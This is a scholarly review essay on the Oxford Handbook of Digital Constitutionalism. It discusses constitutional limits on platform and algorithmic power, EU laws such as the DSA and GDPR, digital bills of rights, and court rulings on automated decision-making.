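# The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism and its agenda

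## Digital constitutionalism before the handbook, to 2023

*The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism* is a collection of scholarly chapters on how constitutional limits on power can work when companies and algorithms share power with states. The chapters have been appearing online since September 2024. The editors are the legal scholars Giovanni De Gregorio (Catholic University of Portugal, Lisbon), Oreste Pollicino (Bocconi University, Milan) and Peggy Valcke (KU Leuven, Belgium).

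Digital constitutionalism is the study of, and the case for, constitutional limits on public and private power in the digital world. Constitutionalism itself is an eighteenth-century political idea with roots in John Locke, the idea that law should limit the power of government and that a government is legitimate only so long as it respects those limits. Constitutions put this into practice with lists of rights, separate branches of government and courts that can strike down what the other branches do. These limits apply to the state, while a private company generally owes people only what ordinary legislation requires. In the EU, a company also has a fundamental right of its own, the freedom to conduct a business.

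*Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (De Gregorio, 2022) explains that large platforms do not fit this scheme well. A social network alone writes and enforces its terms of service, and Facebook has even set up a court-like Oversight Board. Billions of people live under such rules without a vote on them. De Gregorio uses the American scholar Jack Balkin's term for this, the algorithmic society, in which large platforms stand between states and people, and algorithms help govern those people. Platforms can also put pressure on governments. In February 2021, when Australia was about to make platforms bargain with news publishers, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users, and within days the government was negotiating.

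Private power is not new. Sports federations, for example, have long run a whole sector by their own rules. Celeste (2019), in *Digital constitutionalism*, grants that companies could always violate rights, but argues that they are now more likely to, because a few firms control so much of the everyday life of so many people. Pollicino (2023), in *The quadrangular shape of the geometry of digital power(s)*, also sees a difference in kind, because private operators have never before had so much power over public debate.

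### Horizontal effect and the state action doctrine

In *Prager University v. Google*, decided in 2020, a US federal appeals court considered whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, applies to YouTube. Prager University, a conservative media organisation and not a university, had sued because YouTube restricted access to some of its videos. Ruling in its favour would have given the amendment horizontal effect, meaning that a fundamental right applies between private parties and not only against the state. The court refused. Under the state action doctrine, most US constitutional rights bind only government, and YouTube does not become part of government by being very large or by inviting the public to speak. Pollicino writes that the doctrine reflects the value Americans place on private autonomy, since a judge who enforced the Bill of Rights between private persons would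 be bringing the state into their dealings.

European judges have been more willing to apply basic rights between private parties. In *Lüth* (1958), the German Constitutional Court held that civil courts must read private law in the light of basic rights, which gives those rights indirect horizontal effect. The European Court of Justice (ECJ), the EU's highest court, went further in *Defrenne II* (1976), holding that an air stewardess could rely on the treaty guarantee of equal pay directly against her employer, although the text addressed only the member states.

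### A suspended account in Milan

Suppose a large platform suspends the account of a woman in Milan. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), she can demand a statement of reasons, which must set out the facts, identify the law or term of service she allegedly broke, and disclose what part automation played in the decision. She also has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Whether or not she complains first, she can take the dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith but is not bound by its decision. She can also go to court at any stage.

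She is less certain to succeed by relying on her fundamental rights. The DSA obliges platforms to apply their terms with due regard for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so she can argue that the suspension was disproportionate. She can also ask an Italian judge to interpret her contract in light of freedom of expression, as in *Lüth*. It is much less clear whether she could invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights directly against the platform. The ECJ has applied some Charter provisions between private parties, in a line of cases that Pollicino finds "not always entirely transparent", and the platform would invoke its own freedom to conduct a business.

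A banned user may not need constitutional language to challenge her exclusion. Celeste describes a 1999 case in which a regional court in Bonn ordered the owner of a chat forum to readmit a banned user because the owner had set no clear rules beforehand. The judges relied on the principle of good faith in the German civil code and did not invoke freedom of expression.

The same user in Chicago has much weaker legal protection. The First Amendment does not bind the platform, and no federal statute gives her the DSA's rights to reasons and a complaint. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields the platform from most liability whether it takes content down or leaves it up. Her rights against the platform come mainly from a contract that the platform drafted. She would have a stronger claim if a public official had blocked her from an official account, since US courts have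 treated that as government conduct.

The American position still has some merit. Pollicino warns that if judges held platforms to the standard that binds the state, platforms would struggle to act against lawful but harmful material, such as disinformation. Full horizontal effect would restore the Milan user's account in some cases, but in others it would leave more of this material in her feed.

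The DSA is one of several EU laws that the literature often discusses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The DSA covers online intermediaries and content, and its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its companion law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, limits the market power of the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". The AI Act, proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

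### From internet bills of rights to three stages of EU policy

The phrase "digital constitutionalism" is older than any of these laws. The legal scholar Nicolas Suzor used it in 2010 to describe the search for limits on the companies that run virtual communities. Lex Gill, Dennis Redeker and Urs Gasser gave it another sense in their 2015 working paper, *Towards Digital Constitutionalism?*, which examined thirty attempts since 1999 to write a digital bill of rights, or declaration of rights for the digital world. These declarations were often written by civil society groups and often had no legal force. The scholars treated the texts, which ranged from advocacy statements to proposed legislation, as one conversation about rights, governance and power online.

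When Redeker, Gill and Gasser (2018) reworked the study into a journal article on more than thirty such documents, they no longer thought only of limits on states, and accepted that companies can also restrict or advance digital rights. They also took up societal constitutionalism, the theory that parts of society other than the state, such as markets or platforms, can have constitutions of their own. Its main proponent, Gunther Teubner, describes norms that develop within a social sector and only later become law. On that reading, a campaigners' manifesto may be an early stage of constitutional law, and Brazil's 2014 internet statute, the Marco Civil, is a case where such norms became law.

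Celeste doubts that things have got that far. He takes the large number of declarations as a sign that society has not yet agreed on the norms. He also thinks the mapping exercise is wrong about where to look for success, because a declaration can succeed without ever becoming enforceable if courts and legislators absorb its principles one by one.

Celeste began his own theory by trying to bring order to twenty years of scholarship, in which he found no agreement on whose power digital constitutionalism should limit or by what instrument. One author relied on ordinary private law, such as contract and competition law. Another wanted American courts to apply the constitution to companies, and Suzor wanted to build constitutional principles into contract law. Celeste separated the values from the instruments used to implement them. He defines digital constitutionalism as "the ideology that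 adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism to the ...", using "ideology" neutrally to mean a structured set of values. He uses a separate term, the "constitutionalisation" of the digital environment, for the statutes, judgments and company rules that implement those values.

The definition has remained useful because it lets one judge a court ruling and a platform's terms of service by the same values. Celeste's account of the mechanism behind it is less convincing. He pictures a constitutional order in equilibrium, which digital technology disturbs by widening people's capacity to exercise rights, multiplying threats to those rights and shifting power to companies. New norms, such as a right to internet access or data protection law, then arise to restore the balance. He compares this to Newton's third law of motion, which implies that similar disturbances should produce similar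 reactions. Yet the disturbance from platforms has produced a large legal reaction in Europe and a small one in the United States, so the explanation must include more local causes.

Pollicino's book *Judicial Protection of Fundamental Rights on the Internet* (2021) looked for digital constitutionalism in the courts. Pollicino gives two reasons why judges matter even more online than elsewhere. First, legislators fall behind the technology so regularly that they prefer to do nothing, which leaves judges to balance competing rights in hard cases. Second, because the internet crosses borders, someone has to decide whose law applies, usually a court. *Google Spain* (2014) is the standard example. A Spanish man wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. The ECJ held that EU data protection law applied to the American company's search engine, and that people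 can in some circumstances have such links removed, which is known as the right to be forgotten.

De Gregorio placed the courts in a longer history. He outlined that history in an article, *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union*, and developed it in his 2022 book, which divides EU policy into three stages.

The earliest phase is digital liberalism, exemplified by the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under it, a company that hosted other people's content was not liable for that content unless it learned that the content was unlawful and failed to remove it promptly. Member states could not order general monitoring. Legislators wanted online trade to grow and had borrowed the approach from the United States. According to De Gregorio, they did not foresee that the risk of liability would give hosts a reason to delete content when in doubt, which left decisions about speech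 to companies with a commercial interest in caution.

Judicial activism followed once the Charter became binding in 2009. De Gregorio contrasts two judgments. In *Google France* (2010), the ECJ still treated a search engine's liability for advertisements as a matter of market rules. In *Scarlet* (2011), it ruled that a Belgian court could not make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for copyright infringements. Its grounds now included the customers' rights to data protection and to receive information, as well as the provider's freedom to do business.

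In the third stage, digital constitutionalism proper, legislators take over again from the judges. Pollicino dates this shift from the GDPR, which wrote much of the ECJ's case law into legislation and treated data protection as a fundamental right. The 1995 directive had treated it largely as a condition for moving data around the single market.

De Gregorio's scheme offers a reason why Europe reacted, which Celeste's analogy from physics leaves open. He argues that Europe reacted because its post-war constitutions put human dignity first and do not tolerate the abuse of rights, whereas US policy held to the First Amendment and left platforms alone. His stages are a little too neat as a chronology and work better as a description of which institution was leading at the time. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, two years before *Google Spain*, so legislators were already acting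 while the judges were at their most active.

*Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* also appeared in 2022, edited by Hans-W. Micklitz, Pollicino, Amnon Reichman, Andrea Simoncini, Giovanni Sartor and De Gregorio, two of whom later edited the handbook. The book came out of a research group of the International Association of Constitutional Law, which had held its first conference in Florence in 2019. It widened the subject from platforms to algorithms in general, including those the state uses. Its first part deals with threats to rights and democracy from algorithms in justice, policing and welfare, its second with regulation, and its third with the responsibilities of private actors.

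Micklitz and colleagues say lawyers can either redraw the boundaries of constitutional law to cover platforms or rethink how constitutional and private law relate, including the state's duty to regulate. They also warn that procedures from before the computer age may catch rights violations too late to matter, a problem that the older debate about horizontal effect had mostly passed over.

### The four corners of digital power

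Balkin had described online free speech as a triangle of states, users and platforms. In a 2023 article, Pollicino replaces the triangle with a quadrangle whose corners are dimensions of digital power: space, values, actors and remedies.

Space concerns territory. In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, but its cables and servers are located in physical countries, and courts soon asserted jurisdiction. In *Google Spain*, the ECJ applied EU law to a foreign company. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it invalidated a directive on the storage of communications data, in part because the directive did not require companies to keep the data within the EU.

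Values explain why courts facing the same technology reach different results. Pollicino finds "digital trust" in the US Supreme Court, which in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) struck down limits on indecent material online and welcomed a new marketplace of ideas. He finds "digital distrust" in the European Court of Human Rights, which in *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015) accepted that a news site could be liable for its readers' comments. Pollicino admits to simplifying, and his account of the European court needs qualifying, because De Gregorio notes that it has repeatedly warned that liability for what users write can chill free expression.

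In Pollicino's account of the actors, companies turn from economic operators into private powers. It starts from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's 1999 argument that "code is law", since software can permit or prevent conduct much as a statute does. Decisions had therefore moved from legislators to programmers. From about 2010, Pollicino adds, they moved again, to learning algorithms whose workings are often opaque. Competition law, which is applied after the event to correct a market, could not deal with this kind of power.

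As a remedy, Pollicino proposes a procedural digital constitutionalism. In his account, the GDPR and the later sector laws on copyright, audiovisual media and terrorist content rested on European values and applied field by field. With the DSA and DMA, the EU turned to rules that apply across sectors and give people procedures to use against a company. His example of what goes wrong without such procedures is *Google Spain*, in which the ECJ created a right and left Google to weigh it against the public's right to know, with no guidance on how to hear the people concerned. Google lost the case but ended up with more power than before. For his remedy Pollicino adapts an American term, "due (data) process", and the Milan user's statement of reasons and complaint are a fair example of it.

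He also sees the opposite danger, that procedure with no values behind it becomes "procedural fetishism". A platform could give a user impeccable reasons for a decision it should never have been allowed to make. He does not claim to know whether the DSA and DMA will work, since he was writing only months after their adoption.

More broadly, Pollicino hopes that procedures will spread between legal systems more easily than values do. He compares only the EU and the United States because he is studying liberal democracies, a choice relevant to the complaint about Western premises in Golia's *Critique of digital constitutionalism*. Americans may never accept how Europeans rank privacy against speech, but they have known due process for centuries, and Pollicino expects them to resist the DSA's approach less than the GDPR's. However, the due process clauses of the US Constitution bind government,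 as the First Amendment does, so the suspended user in Chicago would still need a legislature to enact the procedure.

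## How the handbook was assembled and how it divides the field, 2024 to 2026

The handbook has come out in instalments. Princeton University Library's catalogue record, which draws on information from July 2024, includes a publisher's note that the book was still in development and that chapters would be added to its table of contents as they passed review. The online edition opened on 19 September 2024, and more chapters followed in 2025. One of them, Biber's *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe* (2025), which shares its main title with De Gregorio's book, appeared on 21 August. The forty-chapter hardback seems not to have come out yet. In late November 2026 the London law bookseller Wildy still listed it as due in December, at £175.

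Readers of the finished volume should therefore check the date of each chapter. The first duties under the AI Act, for example, took effect in February 2025, when some chapters were already online. The hardback is too expensive for most readers outside a university, but some authors have deposited copies of their chapters in open repositories, as Biber has at the University of Luxembourg.

### Old principles for new holders of power

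The three editors wrote the opening chapter with Victoria Hendrickx. Its title, "Digital Constitutionalism: A Reframing of Rights and Powers", echoes the subtitle of De Gregorio's 2022 book. The publisher's description of the handbook also starts from Balkin's algorithmic society, but it adds societal organisations to the states and companies that share power, and it adds AI agents to the tools they use.

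Two of the editors, De Gregorio and Pollicino, set out the programme in a blog post of 12 November 2024. They begin with the social contract, the idea that people submit to a state in return for protection. Constitutional law developed around public authorities because this theory gives them a monopoly on violence. They argue that algorithms have changed who governs and how, since companies now regulate speech and settle disputes, which the state traditionally did. They add that European legislators have furthered this change by making platforms more responsible for content.

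Even so, they want lawyers to reinterpret the existing principles and apply them to companies as well as states, rather than adopt new ones. One example is the old rule that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. A platform violates that rule, although it is not a court, when it writes its terms, accuses a user of breaking them and then rejects her complaint. Reinterpreting the rule means working out what a company would have to do to satisfy it, such as paying for outside review. Someone who would rather replace it might reply that a rule made for courts cannot fit a firm that makes millions of decisions a day.

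The cautious course has a practical advantage, because judges already know how to use the old principles. But a principle can be reinterpreted so broadly that it no longer excludes much, as when "accountability" covers an election, a lawsuit and a company's transparency report. De Gregorio and Pollicino give no test for when a reinterpretation has gone too far.

Their other, more political aim is to democratise digital rule-making, so that civil society takes part alongside governments and companies. They leave open who would choose the civil society groups, and how much influence a campaign with five staff would have compared with Google.

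### The four parts

After the opening chapter, De Gregorio and colleagues divide the field as follows.

| Part | Chapters | Question | Some of its subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 9 | What becomes of the basic ideas of constitutional law when companies also hold power? | Rule of law, democracy, sovereignty, due process, horizontal effect |
| Dynamics | 9 | What economic, political and social forces are changing power and law online? | Information capitalism, authoritarianism, digital bills of rights, internet governance |
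| Areas | 15 | How can law protect rights and limit power in particular fields? | AI, content moderation, data protection, competition, courts, work, copyright |
| Nuances | 6 | How does the subject look from one region or country? | Latin America, Europe, Asia, Africa, the United States, Australia |

The divisions between the parts are loose in places. Francesca Bignami and Giorgio Resta's chapter on extraterritoriality, the reach of one country's law into another, is in Dynamics but would fit equally well in Principles, beside Dan Svantesson's on territory and jurisdiction. Areas resembles a law faculty's course list, with separate chapters for consumer protection, competition law and criminal justice. No part is devoted to AI, although five of the fifteen titles in Areas refer to AI, algorithms or prediction.

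The editors made a more debatable choice in Principles, where they list Claudia Haupt's chapter, "Horizontal Effects of Fundamental Rights", alongside democracy and the rule of law. A German lawyer trained on *Lüth* might well call horizontal effect a principle, but many American lawyers would call it a technique that their courts have mostly rejected. For them, the principle is closer to the state action doctrine.

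Amnon Reichman, Giovanni Sartor and Ruta Liepina write about the rule of law at what their title calls the "Private – Public Interface". The rule of law requires those who hold power to act under public and reasonably stable rules that someone independent can enforce. It is hard to apply when a state and a company act together. Europol, the EU's police agency, has a unit that looks for terrorist material online and refers it to platforms. Each platform then decides under its own terms whether to remove it. If it does, the user loses her post because the police referred it, but no official has issued an order that she could easily challenge in court.

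Monika Zalnieriute and Tatiana Dancy's title, "Due Process: From Procedure to Substance in Digital Constitutionalism", names a distinction on which Pollicino's remedy depends. Procedural due process concerns how someone makes a decision, such as whether the person affected had notice and a chance to reply. Substantive due process concerns whether anyone should have the power to make it at all. A city that scans every face in a crowd and offers an appeal form to people the software misidentifies has supplied some procedure. An appeal form cannot answer the substantive objection that the city should not be scanning the crowd. Zalnieriute had already written against "procedural fetishism", the danger that Pollicino concedes in his own proposal.

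### What declarations of rights have achieved

The chapter on digital bills of rights, by Edoardo Celeste, Clara Iglesias Keller and Dennis Redeker, went online in September 2024 and is directly relevant to the editors' hopes for civil society. The Digital Constitutionalism Network summarizes it in detail in *New Chapter on Digital Bills of Rights*. All three authors and De Gregorio belong to this research network.

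Researchers have far more documents to work with than in 2015, when Gill, Redeker and Gasser studied thirty declarations. Celeste and colleagues later counted more than two hundred. In June 2025 Redeker presented a new version of the network's database, which holds over 300 documents from 1992 to 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #80 Launch of the Digital Constitutionalism Database v2* (2025). Intergovernmental organisations have adopted the most in recent decades, followed by civil society groups. Governments and companies also wrote some of the documents.

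Celeste, Iglesias Keller and Redeker describe these groups as transnational advocacy networks, which work in two phases. In the formulation phase, a group brings many people together to decide what the text will say. In the advocacy phase, it takes the text to legislators, companies and anyone else who could put the rights into practice. The document also helps the network recruit members, which in turn helps it promote the document more widely. The three scholars see civil society as pursuing the common good because it lacks a company's financial motives. That is too generous as a general rule, since campaign groups depend on donors and can disagree about what the common good requires.

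Their African case began with a meeting of 23 civil society groups in Kenya in 2013. Over the next year, the drafters produced the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, whose thirteen articles cover topics including privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. They presented it at the 2014 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, and then took it to national policymakers. In Nigeria, it influenced the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill of 2016, which legislators passed in 2019 but the president declined to sign. The campaign had more success with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a semi-judicial body of the African Union, which updated its declaration on freedom of expression in light of the text.

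The Feminist Principles of the Internet had a similar history. The Association for Progressive Communications drafted them, and campaigners adapted them to local languages and cultures. They influenced a 2015 Philippine declaration, whose drafters gave it a more constitutional tone. The declaration came to nothing after the country elected a new president in 2016.

Brazil did put such principles into law with the Marco Civil, which covers net neutrality, privacy and freedom of communication. Admirers call it the "Internet Constitution", but Celeste, Iglesias Keller and Redeker find that enforcement has been inadequate and uneven.

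These cases fit Celeste's earlier view that a declaration can succeed without becoming enforceable, although their success was modest. In Nigeria and the Philippines, the outcome depended on who was president. The three scholars picked the two declarations as leading examples of influence, so the average document in a database of 300 has probably achieved less. If the editors want civil society to share in making the rules, it will need some formal role in the process, because drafting a good declaration does not give a group a vote.

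### Africa, Latin America and Europe

Lukman Abdulrauf of the University of Ilorin in Nigeria wrote the handbook's chapter on Africa, "The Complex Path to Digital Constitutionalism in Africa". *Reimagining constitutionalism in the digital era*, Abdulrauf's essay in honour of the constitutional scholar Charles Manga Fombad, cites that chapter for several of its main claims. A few companies now carry much of Africa's political debate and many of its everyday payments, and supply the cloud and AI systems on which governments increasingly depend. African courts may lack both the technical capacity and the jurisdiction to deal with these companies. Lawyers tend to treat the matter as one of competition policy or corporate responsibility rather than constitutional law.

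Abdulrauf takes from Fombad the idea of "symbolic constitutionalism", in which a country has an impressive constitution that does little to restrain its rulers. Presidents get around term limits, and parliaments let them. De Gregorio's European history, by contrast, starts with established courts and legislatures that turned their attention to companies. Abdulrauf argues that African democracies are doubly vulnerable because their constitutions do not yet reliably restrain the state and barely restrain the platforms.

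In June 2021, for example, Twitter, a foreign company, deleted a post by Nigeria's elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, under its own rules. His government then suspended Twitter throughout the country for seven months, cutting off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. In 2022 the court of the Economic Community of West African States ruled that the suspension was unlawful.

Abdulrauf proposes a "Constitutionalism 2.0" that keeps the state as the main constitutional actor but adds relations between platforms and their users (a horizontal extension) and regional and transnational regulation (a vertical one). The vertical extension looks more promising, since regional bodies acted on the African Declaration and on the Twitter ban when Nigeria's government would not. A horizontal rule would usually need a national authority to enforce it, and a government that evades its own limits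 could use new powers over platforms to silence its critics. But regional bodies also rely on the same governments to carry out their decisions.

For Latin America the editors chose Agustina Del Campo, whose chapter, "Driving Digital Constitutionalism One Case at a Time", has a subtitle about the role of judges. Judges there have the power to remake digital law. Brazil's Marco Civil, known as the "Internet Constitution", originally made a platform liable for most user posts only if it disobeyed a court order to remove them. In June 2025, nine months after the chapter on digital bills of rights went online, Brazil's Supreme Court held that this rule was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights enough.

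Nuances also includes a chapter on Europe, in which Biber starts from De Gregorio's three stages and tries to clarify the current one by looking for three kinds of constitutionalism in recent EU laws. One is societal constitutionalism. The others are liberal constitutionalism, which protects individuals against power, and global constitutionalism, which looks beyond any single state. Biber finds all three, in different provisions, and calls the result a "constellation of legalities" in which each may supply what the others lack. The DSA is a rough example. A user's right to reasons is a liberal element, while the voluntary codes of conduct that platforms help to draw up are closer to the societal kind. Biber is hopeful about the combination, but it can also leave gaps, since a company might point to its code when a user asks about her rights.

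### Who wrote it

Sixty-three people wrote the forty chapters, and only Sartor contributed to two. About three quarters of them work at European institutions, including British ones, but this figure is approximate because some hold more than one post. Seven teach at American law schools, and a few others work in Australia, New Zealand or Israel. Abdulrauf appears to be the only author based in Africa, Del Campo the only one in Latin America, and Hiroshi Miyashita, who wrote the chapter on Asia, the only one in East Asia.

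Most of the contributors are academic lawyers. The exceptions include the political theorist Richard Bellamy, the media policy scholar Damian Tambini and the philosopher Wessel Reijers. A few have worked on these problems outside universities. David Kaye, who wrote the chapter on democracy, was the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020 and pressed platforms to moderate content by the standards of international human rights law. Giusella Finocchiaro, who wrote on digital sovereignty, has chaired the UN working group that drafts model laws on electronic commerce.

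Many of the contributors already knew one another's work well. *Constitutional Law in the Algorithmic Society* (Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues, 2021), the opening chapter of the earlier Cambridge volume, has six authors, all of whom are editors of or contributors to the handbook. Roxana Radu, who writes on internet governance, had published an article with De Gregorio in 2022. Giulia Gentile and Orla Lynskey, who each have a chapter in Areas, helped to edit the series in which De Gregorio and Pollicino posted their agenda. Handbooks often grow out of such circles, but this one also includes contributors who doubt the whole concept.

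The circle's influence still shows in the handbook's regional coverage. Outside Nuances, Europe is the only place that any chapter title mentions. Africa and Asia get one chapter each, and neither China nor India has its own. The United States is in Nuances too, so the handbook separates Europe from everyone else more than it separates the West from the rest. Some of this is justified, since the EU has passed much of the legislation that the field studies. The titles also understate the handbook's range, since the chapter on digital bills of rights includes material from Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Brazil.

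But placing a chapter under Principles or Nuances affects which problems look basic. Finocchiaro's chapter on sovereignty, subtitled "A European Perspective on Public and Private Powers", is in Principles. Abdulrauf's chapter is in Nuances, although a government that relies on foreign companies' cloud and AI systems has a sovereignty problem at least as basic as any in Europe.

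## What the handbook says about AI, platforms and data

Giulia Gentile's chapter on courts is free to read as an accepted manuscript in the University of Essex repository, and the chapters by Biber and by Paul De Hert and Cristina Cocito have public abstracts. The chapters by Micklitz and Sartor on AI regulation, Coglianese and Lobel on administration, Ruschemeier on prediction, De Abreu Duarte on online speech and Tambini on platforms are behind a paywall. Earlier work by these authors is the best guide to their views.

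### Algorithms in government

Hans-W. Micklitz and Giovanni Sartor wrote "AI Regulation and Constitutional Governance", the first chapter in Areas. Both had earlier helped to develop Claudette, a program that checks online terms of service for clauses that may be unfair under EU consumer law. Consumer groups can use algorithms like this against companies, which people can easily overlook when they debate how to limit algorithms.

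Cary Coglianese sees promise in the state's use of algorithms too. He and Orly Lobel wrote the handbook chapter "Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance". In the earlier *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argued that US administrative law could readily accommodate agencies that rely on machine learning. Used responsibly, the technology might even serve that law's main values of expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the present system does.

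The argument of Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* depends on comparing algorithms with real officials rather than ideal ones. It begins with the errors and biases of individual and collective human judgement. Two clerks may decide the same benefits claim differently, and neither may be able to say why. By contrast, an agency that trains a model has to specify mathematically what it should optimise. This helps explain why Coglianese thinks algorithms could be more faithful agents of democratic institutions. His main reservation is that an automated state might have less empathy.

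Hannah Ruschemeier wrote the chapter "Prediction Power as a Challenge for the Rule of Law". In earlier work, Ruschemeier treats prediction power as an imbalance of information between companies and everyone else. Suppose a million people let an app record how they type, and some of them tell it that they have depression. The company can use this data to train a model that estimates whether a stranger is depressed, even if that person has told nobody. Ruschemeier argues that the GDPR reproduces this imbalance instead of correcting it, and that fines do not change the business model.

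The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Coglianese asks whether an agency decides well and Ruschemeier asks who should be able to make such predictions at all. Both questions arise in the case of SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it for violating the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not check how it worked. The same secrecy would have prevented anyone from making Coglianese's comparison between the software and human inspectors.

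They do conflict over accuracy. If SyRI had been open and nearly always right, Coglianese's case for it would have been stronger, but so would Ruschemeier's worry about a state that can infer so much about its citizens. An agency could partly satisfy both by building its own model for one stated purpose and barring every other use, but not by buying scores from a company that keeps its method secret.

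### Courts as regulators and users of AI

*Loomis*, one of the main cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (Gentile, 2026), concerned such a secret score in an American court. Wisconsin police caught Eric Loomis driving a car that had been used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer. The sentencing judge considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The tool took gender into account, and its developer would not disclose how it weighed the answers to its questionnaire.

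In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process. It acknowledged evidence that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk, and it required future reports to warn judges of the tool's limits. It also believed Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. Gentile thinks the court understated the danger and regrets that it provided no safeguard against secrecy. This criticism is a little harsh, since the warnings must mention the secrecy, but a warning still doesn't give a defendant the information needed to challenge the score.

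Gentile prefers three European rulings that put legal conditions on automation:

- **France, 2018.** The Constitutional Council allowed fully automated administrative decisions because the statute required agencies to disclose the algorithm and to be able to explain it in detail, and because people could go to court. An agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can rewrite its own rules without the agency's control.
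- **Italy, 2019.** An algorithm had sent some of the highest-scoring new teachers far from home while lower scorers got posts nearby. The Council of State held that such an algorithm must be comprehensible and open to full review by judges, and found the allocation unlawful.
- **EU, 2022.** In *Ligue des droits humains*, on the screening of air passengers, the ECJ warned that an opaque system could deprive people of an effective remedy. It ruled out self-learning systems for this purpose.

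The French and EU rulings restrict the technology Coglianese's argument relies on, though an agency might comply by training a model once and not updating it afterwards. All three concern public power. The same law can also apply to a private company whose scores others use, as the ECJ held in *SCHUFA* (2023). Lenders relied heavily on a German agency's credit scores, and the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision under the GDPR, even though the lender made the final lending decision.

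Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, draws from *SCHUFA* the general rule that the law should treat a decision as automated if a score largely determines the outcome, whoever signs it. Under that rule, the Wisconsin judges would have had to ask how much the score influenced Loomis's sentence. Loomis might still have lost, given what the judges believed about the sentence.

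Gentile also considers whether AI can help courts with two crises, backlogs and political attacks. China's "smart courts" have reportedly reduced backlogs, and a British judge who used ChatGPT for a legal summary called it "jolly useful". Many lawyers would limit AI to administration and leave judging to judges. Gentile doubts that the two can be kept separate, because even a remote hearing may change how a judge receives an argument. The British government also cut legal aid while it spent heavily on digital courts that fell behind schedule, so litigants lost support before they saw the benefits of the new system.

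Gentile also does not expect AI to calm the political attacks. More predictable judges might attract fewer complaints, but they might also be worse at adapting the law to new abuses of power and easier for a government to control. If software decides a case and nobody can explain how, the losing party has a new grievance. Some of Gentile's evidence is indirect, such as the studies of online teaching used to support the point about remote hearings. The comparison with football is better, because fans and managers now argue about the video referees that the sport introduced to end arguments over decisions.

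The manuscript dates from about March 2024. Its objection that AI is inaccurate weakens as the systems improve, but the need for reasons remains, because a person who loses a case is entitled to them even when the decision is correct. Later in 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about a child's right to health. Pollicino reports that the court held that AI may assist a judge's reasoning but may not replace it.

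### Platforms: complaint or choice

According to its subtitle, Francisco de Abreu Duarte's chapter on content moderation covers "three models for the Future of Online Speech". His doctoral thesis, *The digital equilibrium* (De Abreu Duarte, 2024), treats more than twenty years of EU speech regulation as a bargaining game in which governments, companies and individuals cooperate with or threaten one another. He finds that governments and companies have consistently ignored individuals.

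He wants individuals to have a prominent role in governing online speech and argues that "voice", or ways of being heard, cannot achieve this alone. Facebook's experiment with user votes supports his argument. In 2012 the company asked its users whether to abolish the votes. Most of the roughly 670,000 people who took part opposed this, but Facebook abolished the votes anyway. The result would have been binding only if 30 per cent of its roughly one billion users had voted.

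De Abreu Duarte's alternative is a "Curators Model" based on middleware, software that sits between a platform and its users. The platform would still host the posts, but users could choose among competing algorithms to decide what they see. They might choose a curator run by a newspaper or a church, for example. The social network Bluesky already lets users pick feeds that other people built. It is unclear whether the Curators Model is one of the three in the chapter's title.

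This conflicts with Pollicino's procedural remedies, since a statement of reasons and a complaint are both forms of voice. Each approach covers a gap in the other. A curator could improve what the suspended user in Milan reads but could not restore her account. An appeal might restore the account without giving her any control over her feed. The DSA gives users a little choice by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, although the platform still designs it. Curators would also need money and data, and a few large firms could come to dominate that market too.

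Damian Tambini's chapter, "Constitutionalising Platform Governance", is in the part on Dynamics. Tambini has long studied self-regulation and co-wrote *Codifying Cyberspace* (2008), on the codes of conduct that internet and media industries wrote for themselves. A code can address a new problem faster than a statute, but a company that helps to write its own limits has a reason to make them loose.

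### What data protection adds

In *The added value of data protection within the framework of digital constitutionalism*, De Hert and Cocito (2024) describe how the purpose of constitutional law changed. Its original purpose was to limit the three branches of the state and balance them against one another. The welfare state and the surveillance state then brought new holders of power into government, with their own agendas. The purpose of constitutionalism therefore expanded to include guiding power as well as limiting it.

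De Hert and Serge Gutwirth had drawn a related distinction in 2006. They called privacy a tool of opacity because it blocks the use of power, and data protection a tool of transparency because it mostly allows that use on conditions. Privacy rules, for example, stop the police from entering a home without a warrant. Under data protection rules, a tax office can use salary records, but it must state its purpose, correct its mistakes and answer to an independent regulator. On this view, data protection is useful because a modern state needs personal data to pay pensions and run hospitals, so simply banning the use of that data would not help.

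Ruschemeier criticises this second kind of rule because guiding a practice also helps to make it legitimate. In the example of the stranger and the app, the GDPR applies when the company uses its model on her, because the resulting estimate is personal data. It restricts the model itself much less, especially if the company trained it on anonymised records. She can object to one prediction but not to the company's ability to make it. De Hert's distinction suggests that legislators could prohibit some predictions outright. The AI Act does this in a few cases, for example by banning systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or profile.

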